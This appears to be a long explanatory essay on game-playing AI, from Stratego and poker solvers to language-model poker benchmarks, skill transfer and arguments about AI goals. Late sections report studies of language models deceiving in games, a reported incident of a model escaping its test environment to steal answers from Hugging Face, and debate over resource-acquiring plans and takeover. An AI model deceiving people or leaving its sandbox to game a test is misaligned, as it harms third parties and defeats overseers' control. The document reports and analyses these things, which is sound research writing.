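CFR was no use for Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag, learning what an opposing piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of a player's pieces, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in hold'em. A table of regrets would be impossibly large, and so would a search that considered every arrangement the opponent might have.

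For DeepNash, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave up both CFR and search. They trained a neural network by self-play. To keep the two sides from cycling endlessly, as learners in games with hidden information can, they changed the payoffs:

adjusted payoff = payoff − η log(p / r) + η log(q / s)

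Here p is the player's probability of choosing the action they took, and r is the probability of that action under a fixed reference strategy. The opponent's corresponding probabilities are q and s, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A player's reward therefore falls when they choose an action more often than the reference strategy does, and the opponent's reward rises by the same amount.

With these payoffs, learning settles on a single pair of strategies. This pair is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, because the penalty keeps it near the reference. The algorithm then makes the pair the new reference and starts again. Repeating this provably leads to an equilibrium in simple two-player zero-sum games, but for Stratego the evidence that it works is how well the program played.

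DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and placed third in its rankings. In one game it bluffed by chasing a strong enemy piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as though the Scout were the top-ranked 10. The opponent sent a Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. Nobody had programmed DeepNash to bluff, so a program can learn to bluff without CFR, as long as it trains in a game where bluffing helps it win.

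Ataraxos went further. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes its 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He earned a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Training the program cost a few thousand dollars.

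Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned through self-play with a penalty that kept its strategy from changing too much. The penalty and the updates both started large and were reduced as training went on. A second network, trained on the finished program's games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws some likely arrangements from this network, tries its candidate moves against each one, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well. This is in effect one more step of training for that decision alone. Sampling removes the need to list every possible arrangement, a requirement that had made the poker programs' style of search impossible.

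Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of Stratego, and for the card games Hanabi, which is fully cooperative, and dou dizhu, which sets one player against a team of two. Their programs beat three leading human players at Barrage Stratego and the best previous programs at the card games. The researchers call all the programs Ataraxos, but they built a separate one for each game.

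Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), the last two of whom had worked on DeepStack, used an even simpler method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, using an ordinary policy gradient method that rewarded only wins. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

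These projects used less and less of the poker programs' methods. ReBeL and Student of Games kept CFR. DeepNash kept only the aim of reaching an equilibrium through self-play, and the Generals.io program kept little more than self-play. People still had to choose each game and define what counted as winning. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their Stratego simulator runs millions of moves a second, but few activities outside games have rules exact enough for such a simulator.

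### Licences and military contracts

Sandholm founded two companies to apply the research. Strategic Machine has an exclusive licence to the Libratus technology, and Strategy Robot works on defence. Brown and Sandholm disclosed in 2019 that they owned stakes in both companies. The companies had exclusively licensed earlier game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory, and that code made up most of Pluribus.

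A speaker biography of Sandholm from AMMCS, a mathematics conference, lists the areas in which Strategic Machine offers its services, including business strategy, negotiation, finance, auctions, political campaigns and medical treatment planning. The biography is evidence of what the company wants to sell, but it mentions no customers or results.

The military work is better documented, at least its funding. Quartz reports that the Army Research Office gave Sandholm's laboratory more than $100,000 a year for three years, and cites a WIRED report that the Army had a two-year, $10 million contract with Strategy Robot. According to iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military*, Sandholm declined to discuss the company's projects in detail but said its approach could handle simulated decisions such as where to place military units. Some of the Army's money went to medical research. The U.S. Army's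 *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* describes work by Sandholm and his students on computing treatment plans as still in development.

The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded Strategy Robot another contract, worth up to $2,699,987, in December 2020. In its proposal, which appears in HigherGov's *FA864921C0006*, the company argues that most military settings are games with hidden information, but that planners handle them with simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel". The company also says it had been working on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018. The contract ended in August 2022, and the Air Force committed the full amount. The record does not show whether anyone used the software or whether it produced better plans than human officers.

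The Pentagon was still looking for such a system in May 2026, when the Office of the Secretary of Defense invited companies to propose an AI engine for war games that could compute approximate Nash equilibria through self-play. Sweetspot (2026), a website that tracks government contracts, lists "dominant performance over expert human planners" among the requirements. G2Xchange carries what appears to be the same call, which describes present planning as slow and says it explores only a tiny fraction of the possible courses of action. Proposals were due on 24 June. The request does not show that any company could deliver such an engine.

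The public record therefore shows several years of spending, but no result comparable to a 120,000-hand match. That is only weak evidence that the projects failed, because the military would have good reason to keep a success secret. A more basic difficulty is that an equilibrium strategy's guarantee applies only to the game the computer solved. The rules of poker are known exactly, but someone modelling a war has to guess what each side can do and how much it values each outcome. If the enemy has an option that the model leaves out, the computed strategy may be highly exploitable, just as some poker programs were when opponents used unfamiliar bet sizes.

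### Studying and cheating

Many professionals now study with solvers, commercial programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies for poker situations. A player enters the stack sizes, the shared cards and the hands each side might hold, and the solver shows how often to take each action with each hand. Players cannot memorise all these frequencies, so they look for patterns they can apply at the table.

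Poker players learned from Pluribus. They traditionally regard it as a mistake to end one betting round with a call and then open the next with a bet, which they call a "donk bet". Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus did this far more often than professionals do. This is perhaps the clearest case of a program's skill spreading beyond the program, but it spread to poker players, who used it to play poker.

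The same calculations can help people cheat at online poker. Some use a bot that plays for them. Others play their own hands but consult a solver or a library of stored solutions during the hand, which is called real-time assistance. Poker sites generally forbid both but allow players to study between sessions.

A program that plays close to equilibrium is well suited to cheating because it can win without studying its opponents. Pluribus took about 20 seconds a hand when playing against copies of itself, or 180 hands an hour. At that speed, its estimated edge of 48 mbb/game over professionals would be worth about $17 an hour at a table with a $2 big blind, before the site's fees. A cheat could earn more, because most players at such a table are much weaker than those professionals and the cheat could run many copies at once.

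Brown and Sandholm did not release the code for either program, explaining that because people play poker for money, the risks outweighed the benefits. They instead published pseudocode, which describes the main algorithms step by step but cannot be run. Their companies' exclusive licences would also have given them a commercial reason to withhold the code.

The risk of cheating was greater with ReBeL because it could compute a strategy for any stack size in seconds, whereas earlier programs assumed fixed stacks, which are rare in real online games. It also played quickly, averaging less than two seconds a hand. Brown and colleagues gave this risk as one reason for withholding the poker code, and released the code for Liar's Dice because people play that game less competitively. Withholding code made cheating harder but could not prevent it, because the algorithms were public and Pluribus's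 blueprint had taken little computing power, so a skilled programmer could build something similar.

### From poker search to reasoning models

Brown later joined OpenAI, where he worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) traces the idea behind these models partly to poker.

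His account begins with the annual competition for poker programs, which he says "turned into a competition of scaling models". Research groups computed ever larger strategies in advance, and their programs then played almost instantly. Claudico lost to the professionals in 2015. The slides then cover the value of planning during play, using results from the 2017 paper on subgame solving, and Libratus's victory that year. They give Go as another example of the value of planning, since AlphaGo Zero was superhuman with search but not without it.

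Brown then asks, "Is there a general way to scale inference compute in LLMs?" Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to training compute. One simple way to scale it is to have the model answer many times and take the most common answer. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the improvement levelled off before 100 answers.

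Reasoning models instead learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps. Brown's example of training one is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which produced 16 answers to each question during reinforcement learning. Its answers became longer as they became more accurate. According to the slides, o1 worked for seconds at a time, its successor o3 for minutes, and a later OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for hours. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on Brown's talk, also compares reasoning models to the poker and Go programs, which improved greatly when they could plan during play.

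The two kinds of planning have little in common beyond the extra computation. Libratus searched for an equilibrium against an opponent, using an explicit tree that contained every legal action and the payoff at the end of every branch. A reasoning model writes text, usually with no opponent and no list of legal moves. Brown does not describe any reuse of poker strategies or code at OpenAI, and Sandholm's companies held exclusive rights to much of that code. Brown did bring the belief that giving a program more time to think could improve it more than making it larger.

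That belief was not enough to produce a reasoning model, which also depended on how good language models had become. According to Latent Space's 2025 interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, such reasoning could only have emerged after GPT-4. When Sequoia Capital asked whether he had always been convinced that o1 would work, Brown said the direction had seemed promising but "the actual path to get here was never clear". He added that o1 took years of research, much of which led nowhere. His colleague Hunter Lightman, who had long tried to teach language models mathematics, said he had been less confident than Brown at the start.

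## General-purpose language models at the poker table

Libratus was built to play poker, whereas language models have broad abilities and know a lot about poker from the books, forum posts and commentary in their training data. In tests up to May 2026, they still lost clearly to a specialised program. Unlike Libratus, a language model uses a single neural network for all its tasks, so what it learns from poker could change how it behaves elsewhere.

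### Playing a near-equilibrium program

For the GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026, Provost and colleagues had language models each play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against a program called GTO Wizard AI. The models received a written description of each situation and had to reply with an action and their reasons, without using a calculator or any other tool. AIVAT, the luck adjustment described earlier, made the small number of hands more informative.

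The benchmark's makers work for the company that sells GTO Wizard AI as a study aid, so they have a commercial interest in making it look strong. But it does have a good record, having beaten Slumbot by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. These are some of the results against it:

| Player | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 |
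| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 |
| A player who always folds | −646 |
| GPT-4o | −649 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| A player who acts at random | −2,849 |

On the benchmark, GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-4 lost 136, which is more than it would have lost by folding every hand. The best models improved greatly in less than three years. The margins of error for the top five results overlap, so the test does not show which of them is strongest.

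The four specialists who played Libratus lost 147 mbb/game, which is close to GPT-5.3's result. The comparison is rough because GTO Wizard AI may be stronger than Libratus was, and so might have won more from the same people.

The models also needed far more computation per hand than a poker program does. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours, or nearly eight minutes a hand. They cost $1,915, about 13 times the estimated cost of computing Pluribus's entire blueprint.

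### One hand at a time

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 treated its two cards as the same suit when they were not, or the reverse. The mistake usually happened at the start of the hand and affected the rest of it.

Provost and colleagues also charted which hands the models raised, called and folded before the flop. When GPT-5.3 faced a raise in the big blind, it reraised only with the very best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this would know to be careful whenever it reraised. GTO Wizard AI mixes its actions much more, so its bets reveal less about its hand.

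The researchers think the models look for the most profitable play with the hand they hold. The models do not seem to consider the whole range of hands they could have, or how often they would make the same bet with other hands.

Reasoning about one hand at a time cannot produce an equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who thinks only about the Jack has no reason to bet it one time in three rather than never, because the right frequency depends on how often the player bets the King.

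This diagnosis explains why the models are probably easy to exploit, but it doesn't fully explain their scores. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so GPT-5.3 lost through expected-value mistakes, such as those based on misread cards, rather than frequency mistakes. An opponent who studied the model's habits could probably win more than 160 mbb/game from it.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found similar weaknesses in older and smaller models. They tested eight models at Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em, with 100 games per pairing. All eight lost to CFR+ at Leduc hold'em and to Deep CFR, a version of CFR that uses a neural network, at limit hold'em.

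Some models did better against programs that had learned by trial and error without reaching an equilibrium. GPT-4o, for example, won chips at Leduc hold'em from two of the three learning programs. Dai and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models can exploit such opponents. But a player can beat a weak opponent without adapting to its mistakes, as Cepheus did, so these wins do not show that the models adapted. The sample is also small. GPT-4o lost to CFR+ by only 8 chips, and a single game of Leduc hold'em can be worth 14. All eight models lost to CFR+, which is better evidence than any single score.

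Dai and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found three recurring problems. The models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. GPT-4o described a king and a ten as weak, although that hand would win about 60% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote that it should fold a ten and a three, and then raised.

### Giving the models expert advice

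*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that models already know the right poker concepts but often apply the wrong one. It also gives an example of a more basic failure, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but wrote that it held a king and a queen and had "complete air", meaning a worthless hand.

Their system, also called PokerSkill, guides the model through each decision:

1. Ordinary code describes the situation with a few labels, such as the strength of the hand, the pattern of earlier bets and the size of the latest one.
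2. The code uses these labels to find relevant advice in a library that expert players wrote. The library covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. For play before the flop, it says how often to take each action with each hand.
3. The code removes actions that the experts consider unreasonable, and the model chooses from the rest.

Li and colleagues tested three models against GTO Wizard AI, with these results in mbb/game:

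| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |

The guidance cut the losses by about half or more, although the size of Claude Opus 4.7's improvement is very uncertain. Li and colleagues point out that with it, all three models lost less than Slumbot had. GPT-5.5 also did so with the ordinary prompt. A small loss to a fixed equilibrium player is weak evidence that a model would beat Slumbot or is harder to exploit.

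It is unclear how much of the improved play came from the model itself. Li and colleagues describe PokerSkill as "solver-free" because no solver runs during play, but the experts who wrote the advice had studied solver output for years, so equilibrium calculations still influenced the model's play indirectly. Li and colleagues also report that the rules alone do not make a strong strategy, so the model's judgement seems to contribute something.

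Dai and colleagues first tried to improve a model's judgement by fine-tuning it on about 5,000 examples that paired a solver's actions with professional-style explanations, then rewarding it for choosing actions that a CFR solver rated highly. The model sounded more like a professional after training, but it still did not play accurately enough. They got much better results from ToolPoker, in which the model queries a solver for the strategy and mainly explains it.

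In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), Wang, Beardsell and colleagues worked on the models' failure to mix actions. They think human poker writing is part of the cause, because players usually discuss memorable hands and argue for a single best action. In a pilot experiment, they trained an open model on posts from a poker forum. It learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb, but not how to balance a range.

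The researchers therefore extracted rules from more than 250 million solver decisions. They used a decision tree to sort situations by features such as how much each hand stands to win, then turned the path through the tree into written advice. They also showed the language model similar hands that the solver plays differently. Across eight model configurations, this advice cut the average distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100. The models identified the solver's most frequent action 76% of the time, up from 57%.

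The researchers hid the solver's answer for the test hand but used solver calculations about that hand to choose the advice. The result shows that models can follow a good explanation of a mixed strategy, but not that they could work one out alone. No model's weights changed in the experiment. Beardsell also worked on the GTO Wizard Benchmark, and two of the people behind PokerSkill helped write this paper, so much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups.

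Models that can program could also write a poker program instead of playing directly. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to do this and entered the programs in six-player tournaments, where Claude 4 Sonnet's did best. The main equilibrium algorithms are public, so a strong coding model could presumably write a solver and play the strategy it computes.

### Models against one another

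Newer results come mostly from Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind on which language models play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker tournament of 900,000 hands among ten models from early 2026. The models played each set of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

The format encourages opponent modelling, which Libratus and Pluribus did not use. Each match lasts 100 hands, the models can read the full record of the match so far, and both players' cards are revealed after every hand. Their instructions are to play close to equilibrium by default and depart from it to exploit an opponent's tendencies. Models differ in how well they use such a record. In a smaller test of 1,000 tournament hands and a separate memory experiment, *Poker Arena* (2026) found that a lasting memory helped GPT, hurt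 Kimi and made no difference to Claude.

GPT-5.2 won the Game Arena tournament with a profit of 466 mbb/game. Grok 4 came third with 271, although it had lost to GTO Wizard AI by about as much as a player who always folds would. It had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents and made its profit by beating weak ones heavily. A model's results against other models are therefore a poor guide to how close its play is to an equilibrium.

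Skill at one game did not guarantee skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at chess and among the top two at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, but it lost 152 mbb/game at poker.

By autumn, the platform had poker results for 28 models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives standings based on matches up to 8 October. GPT-6 Astra was first with a rating of 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412. These ratings work like chess ratings, so a 27-point lead means GPT-6 Astra should win about 54% of its 100-hand matches against GPT-5.5, though their margins of error overlap. The ranking has no poker results for Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which were among the strongest models in the other games.

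GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/game to GTO Wizard AI in May. GPT-6 Astra appears to be only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at beating other models, so it might also lose to GTO Wizard AI. But Grok 4's results show that this inference is unreliable, and the gap could have narrowed considerably since May.

Even the strongest models still performed unevenly across games. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall rating across Game Arena's ten games, even though it had not played poker. But it came last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw lines to complete squares.

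### Why a network can carry skill between tasks

Training a table of poker strategies can improve only poker play. When CFR raises the probability of bluffing at one decision point, it changes the numbers stored for that point. It would not change a table of chess moves stored on the same computer.

A language model has no separate section for each task. It uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to answer a poker question and a mathematics question. Suppose P measures how well the model plays poker and M how well it does mathematics. A small training step of size α moves the weights in the direction that improves P fastest, which is the gradient ∇P. To a first approximation, mathematics then changes by

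change in M ≈ α × (∇P · ∇M)

The dot product in brackets is positive if the changes that help poker also tend to help mathematics, negative if they tend to hurt it, and close to zero if the two tasks depend on different weights. For separate tables it is exactly zero, because no table entry affects both tasks. Sharing weights therefore makes it possible for poker training to affect mathematics, but does not determine whether it will, or whether the effect will be good.

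The network must also be able to accept the other task as input. ReBeL, the neural-network poker program described earlier, uses the same weights for every poker hand but accepts only poker situations as input, while a language model can take any written text.

### What poker practice did for mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. The same model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. After each game, training made the winner's responses more likely and the loser's less likely.

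Because some seats have an advantage, the researchers compared each result with the recent average for the same game and seat. For example, Player 1 in Kuhn poker loses slightly on average even with perfect play, so an average result in that seat should not count as a failure. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. None of the training games contained questions like these. The average scores were:

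| Model | Before | After training on all three games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Kuhn poker has only three cards, but training on it alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, which is most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues think the model learned general habits of reasoning. They had another language model look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

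A more modest explanation is that the models learned from the games how to use abilities they already had. The first three models in the table are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two already had that training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

The game results support this explanation. Before training, the base model won 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing at random won 31.3%. A model that does worse than random may be giving invalid answers or not acting on its own reasoning. After training on all three games, the model's win rate averaged 59.5% across six games, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% without this training.

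Learning to answer properly probably explains only part of the gain from self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random also gave the model practice at producing answers, but it did not improve performance. Playing against a fixed language model helped less than self-play. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 39.7, a gain about half as large as that from self-play.

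*Stratagem* (2026) builds on SPIRAL and tries to make the learned reasoning more transferable. It is a sign of interest in the method, but it does not independently repeat the original experiment.

Research on training in mathematics has also found mixed results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 open models that do well at mathematics and finds that only some had improved at other tasks. As in SPIRAL, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, transferred more reliably than training it to imitate worked examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the extent of such transfer as "actively debated".

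### Whether practice at bluffing affects honesty

If poker practice can improve a model's mathematics, it might also make the model more willing to mislead people. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on a bluffing game and another on a game with no hidden information, then comparing their honesty on unrelated tasks.

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on Kuhn poker and tic-tac-toe. Comparing the copies could help test whether learning to bluff makes a model less honest, but the study measured reasoning and success at games, not honesty. Its closest measure to honesty was a game called Truth and Deception, which neither copy had practised. The base model won 49.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the copy trained on Kuhn poker won 81.6%, and the copy trained on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%. Practice at bluffing therefore helped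 little or no more than practice at tic-tac-toe. This result concerns skill at one game and doesn't show whether either copy would be less honest with a user.

Other experiments show that language models often deceive in games without being told to, though these experiments do not test whether training on games is the cause. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which some players have information that others lack. Every frontier model tested behaved deceptively, at rates that ranged from 6% to 100% and averaged 73%.

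In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models competing in a sustainability game announced what they would do on their next turn. Their announcements were false 44% of the time when they did not have permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did. Most of the false announcements were empty threats or named the wrong target. In at most about 2% of all announcements, a model promised peace and then attacked. The experimenters counted an announcement as a lie if the model's next action did not match it, so the totals may include some changes of plan.

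Unlike a poker bluff, announcing an attack without intending to make it is a false statement. *Four Bridges* suggests that models learn how deception works from human text, and that reinforcement learning may then encourage deception when it earns a higher reward. If so, the tendency to deceive should appear wherever the incentives are similar. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training.

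A model trained with poker rewards could learn to bet some of its weak hands in poker, or it could learn to mislead others whenever that helps it. Both lessons would produce the same bets and earn the same chips during training, so only tests outside poker would show which one the model had learned.

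## What the poker programs can show about other AI systems

Someone who doubts that advanced AI will have dangerous goals could use the poker programs as evidence:

1. Libratus and Pluribus reason strategically at a superhuman level.
2. They have no open-ended goals.
3. Their skill is of the kind that matters for harder tasks.
4. So other highly capable systems could also lack open-ended goals.

The claims about the programs' skill and goals are mostly well supported. The claim that they have the kind of skill that matters is much weaker, which limits the other systems the conclusion can cover.

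### Superhuman skill without open-ended goals

Libratus's win over four specialists is good evidence of superhuman skill, and Pluribus's smaller edge is weaker evidence. Results against people seem a fair measure because people worry that strategic AI might outmanoeuvre them, although a program can beat every human and still have weaknesses that a well-designed opponent could exploit.

The programs also had no open-ended goals, since their calculations ended with the hand. A critic could reply that this shows little about other AI systems, because a pocket calculator has no open-ended goals either. Both programs could only fold, call or raise, and they observed only cards and bets, so the fact that they did nothing outside the game isn't evidence of restraint.

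Even if the programs were not exercising restraint, anyone who thinks that strategic skill always brings open-ended goals has to explain why these two programs had the skill without the goals. But the critic's point may limit how far the conclusion extends. If the programs lacked such goals because they could not represent anything outside poker, we can learn little from them about systems that can.

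### What poker supplied

Poker resembles business and war in some ways, because players have to act on incomplete information against opponents who may mislead them. But it also supplied four things that most tasks do not:

- Known rules. Programmers could specify every legal bet and the probability of every card. Nobody can list everything a company's founder might do, or every way a rival might respond.
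- A stated payoff. Chips measure success exactly, whereas a short description of a real task usually leaves out things people care about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours, because this is the fastest way to run trials.
- Short, independent hands. Winning one hand gave the programs no advantage in the next. A company's profits from its first year help pay for its second, so building up resources is part of running it well.
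- An exact simulator. The programs could practise as much as their computers allowed, and a bad bluff in training cost nothing. A system that developed drugs would have to learn from experiments, which require laboratories, money and permission.

These features helped make the programs strong and also left little reason for wider aims. A program with exact rules, a perfect simulator and hands that don't affect each other does not need to investigate the world or build up resources.

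A defender of the argument could reply that many large projects contain smaller problems with exact rules, such as scheduling deliveries or checking a proof. People could give these to specialised programs and do the overall planning themselves. That might work for many projects, but people would still have to do the part that is hardest to specify. The poker programs cannot show whether an AI system could take over that part without acquiring broader goals.

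### Plans that acquire resources

Some people who worry about AI think the danger comes from hard tasks themselves, whatever kind of system does them. In *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation about this with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth.

Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to meet many conditions to respect them. An AI system searching for a plan that works is therefore likely to find a harmful one.

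This argument doesn't depend on what the system wants, and it applies even to an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Raemon considers whether a careful researcher could read the oracle's plans and reject the dangerous ones. The researcher might not recognise the dangerous plans, and might have to read a great many plans before finding a good one.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks:

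| Task | Ngo's view of whether Wentworth's argument works |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the problem of aligning AI | Open |
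| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

The argument has the same structure each time, so Ngo asks what makes curing cancer different from winning at chess. Humans need to plan and act on a large scale to cure cancer, but they are poorly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. Ngo sees no obvious reason why a system less agentic than a human, meaning less inclined to make and pursue its own plans, could not also beat humans at curing cancer.

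The poker programs suggest that a task's difficulty alone does not create the danger that a program will try to acquire resources. None of the 64 complete plans in Kuhn poker involves getting a faster computer, and no plan in no-limit hold'em, a far harder game, does either. A search can find a plan for acquiring resources only if its options include one. Nobody knows how to write a list of plans for curing cancer that includes the useful ones and leaves out the harmful ones.

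A commenter on the dialogue similarly suggests that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Another asks why the threshold should be one level of difficulty rather than half or ten times that level, and a third admits that nobody knows exactly where it is.

The same task can also have an isolated version and an open one. One commenter thinks a special-purpose program might make a billion dollars by trading shares, but expects that only a dangerous system could make it by running a company that had to build a product and beat established competitors. The commenter's reason is that it is a short step from outwitting competitors to realising that one could outwit humans in general. Libratus outwitted four people without taking that step, but it had no concept of a person, which a system running a company would need.

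It is also hard to write a complete plan for a large task in advance. A surprising result may force a researcher to rethink the whole problem, so a plan for curing cancer would have to include a step like "do some experiments and work out what they mean". People would then have to trust whatever system carried out that step. Poker is small enough to avoid much of this difficulty. Cepheus's strategy is a complete plan for limit hold'em, and Pluribus's searches during play covered only cards and bets that its programmers had already defined.

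Thorstad questions a different step in arguments like Wentworth's. The fact that power would help with many goals does not show that intelligent agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

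Wentworth could answer that a search that ranks plans only by their chance of success does not reject any on moral grounds. Someone has to add moral constraints, and he thinks this is the hard part. Thorstad replies that language models already understand a good deal of morality. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would behave during a long task in which breaking a rule would help it succeed.

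### Looking outside the game

A general system might not treat even chess as an isolated task. One commenter points out that a person who had to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a chess program, rather than spend years learning the game. Another imagines asking an oracle for the plan most likely to defeat a grandmaster. The oracle advises the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster takes this as a threat to reveal an affair and loses on purpose.

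Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's cybersecurity skills. The model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, 2026, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*).

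Such behaviour was more likely than usual because OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails and the test rewarded skill at exploiting security flaws. Even so, the model went outside the task to get a better result, which Libratus could not have done.

The incident also shows a gap in the argument from poker. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model was pursuing anything beyond doing well on one test, which is not an open-ended goal. If that is right, a system can cause harm outside its task without an open-ended goal, so showing that future systems could lack such goals would not show that they were safe.

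Ngo accepts that a highly agentic and intelligent system would probably do undesirable things if someone asked it to play chess. He points out that it would do so with almost any task, so its behavior is little evidence of which tasks require such a system. He wants to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task will be. If a less agentic system can cure cancer, people could use it instead of building a more dangerous one.

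That would help only if developers built the less agentic system first. AI companies are already training general models to act independently in the real world, as Snider (2026) notes in the otherwise optimistic essay *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. The first system to complete a task may therefore be much more agentic than the task requires.

### What the Riemann proof settles

One of the tasks Ngo thought were probably safe can now serve as a test. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 with important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the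 17 million lines of code prove the hypothesis.

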